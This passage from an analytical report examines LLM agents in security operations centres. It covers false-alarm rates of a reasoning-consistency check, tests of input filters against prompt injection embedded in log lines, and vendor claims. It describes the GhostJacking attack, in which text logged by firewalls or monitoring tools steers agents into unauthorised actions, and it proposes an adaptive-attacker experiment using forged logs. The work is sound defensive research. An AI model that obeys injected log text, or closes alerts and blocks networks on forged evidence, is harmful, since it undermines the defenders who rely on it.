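The check raises about 51 flags a day, of which about one is real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, the flags take more than four hours a day. Because so few are real, analysts may also start dismissing flags without looking, as they do with approval requests.

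Better detection would hardly help, because a check that caught every manipulated decision would still raise about 51 flags a day. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave about two flags a day, and roughly half would be real.

Koutidis and colleagues found that their input filter wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless log lines, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Because this estimate is based on a single mistake, the true rate could be nearly 0.5%, or about five false alarms a day in this example. The harmless lines came from public log collections, so a SOC would have to measure the rate on its own logs.

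The same problem affects triage results. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts came from an attack, and about 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, about one escalated alert in 13 would be real. Reviewing only the escalated alerts might still be a great improvement on reading all 1,000, but most of them would be false alarms, unlike in the test.

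A SOC could reduce the burden by having ordinary code investigate each flag before an analyst sees it. In the health-check case, the code could look up the company's schedule of health checks and escalate the flag only if it found no matching entry. The 10% of manipulated decisions that the check missed would need another safeguard, such as regular review of a random sample of closed alerts.

### What vendors have published

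D3 Security's *From Alert Overload to Automated Triage* describes four modes for its product, Morpheus. They range from fixed playbooks with no AI to end-to-end triage and response, with approval gates that customers can configure. Buyers can see from this who approves what, but the document does not measure how often a prompt injection in a log could get a real alert closed. They would have to ask for those results separately.

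Clone Systems, a security company that employs three of the four researchers behind the Koutidis paper, has published an injection test in which its filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs. The same model caught 50 without the filter. The company left the filter's prompts largely at their default settings to avoid fitting them to the test. It also released the code for rebuilding the collection of inputs, so outsiders could repeat the test.

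Koutidis and colleagues used a fixed set of 200 hostile inputs. They took 150 from benchmarks of attempts to make a model break its safety rules and placed them in text formatted like log entries, then disguised some of these to make the other 50. Catching such requests is weak evidence that the filter would detect a false claim about a health check. Screening requests first with a smaller model made the system much faster, but it then caught only 58% of the hostile inputs.

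Koutidis and colleagues also looked at Microsoft's Guided Response, which uses language models to help run a SOC's tools. They say its published evaluation does not cover how well it withstands hostile text in logs. Microsoft may have tested this privately.

Outsiders have tested filters from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nasr and colleagues reported poor results, as did Shah. These filters are components that a SOC product might include, so the results do not show how well any complete product works.

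Outside researchers also demonstrated the wider attack at DEF CON in August 2026. Their technique, "GhostJacking", uses data from Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry to steer agents towards unauthorised actions. In the Cloudflare case, the firewall blocked a hostile request but recorded its text in a log, which an agent with access to production systems later read. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all the reported attacks took place in controlled laboratory tests. These tests show that the attack is possible, but they do not measure how common it is or how often it would succeed against a particular SOC.

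IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that people review such alerts and logs themselves. That would help with the riskiest decisions, but a SOC that manually reviewed every alert would have little reason to use an agent.

Buyers also cannot assume that a product uses the designs with the best research results. Someone at the security company Sophos wrote in a 2026 SC Media article that no mainstream agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The article's examples are mostly coding assistants, so specialised SOC products may differ.

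### The missing experiment

None of the six SOC studies in the table uses an adaptive attacker to test an agent that can carry out containment and has a reasoning-consistency check. These studies are a small part of a fast-growing literature, so someone else may have run such a test.

The parts already exist separately: AIDA's models that challenge and judge a verdict, Canale's adaptive attacker, and AttriGuard's comparison of two runs.

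A team could combine these parts using Canale's published simulator. The agent would be able to close alerts, isolate machines and block addresses, and the attacker would know how the check worked. In some cases the attacker would write a health-check story to get an alert closed, and in others forge log entries to make the agent block the network gateway.

The team would run every case with and without the check, and count missed attacks, containment actions that caused harm, and cases sent to analysts. It would also test the agent on days of ordinary work with no attacks. In some runs, the team should replace the attacker's text with meaningless text and allow the same number of retries, to measure how often the agent's answer changes by chance.
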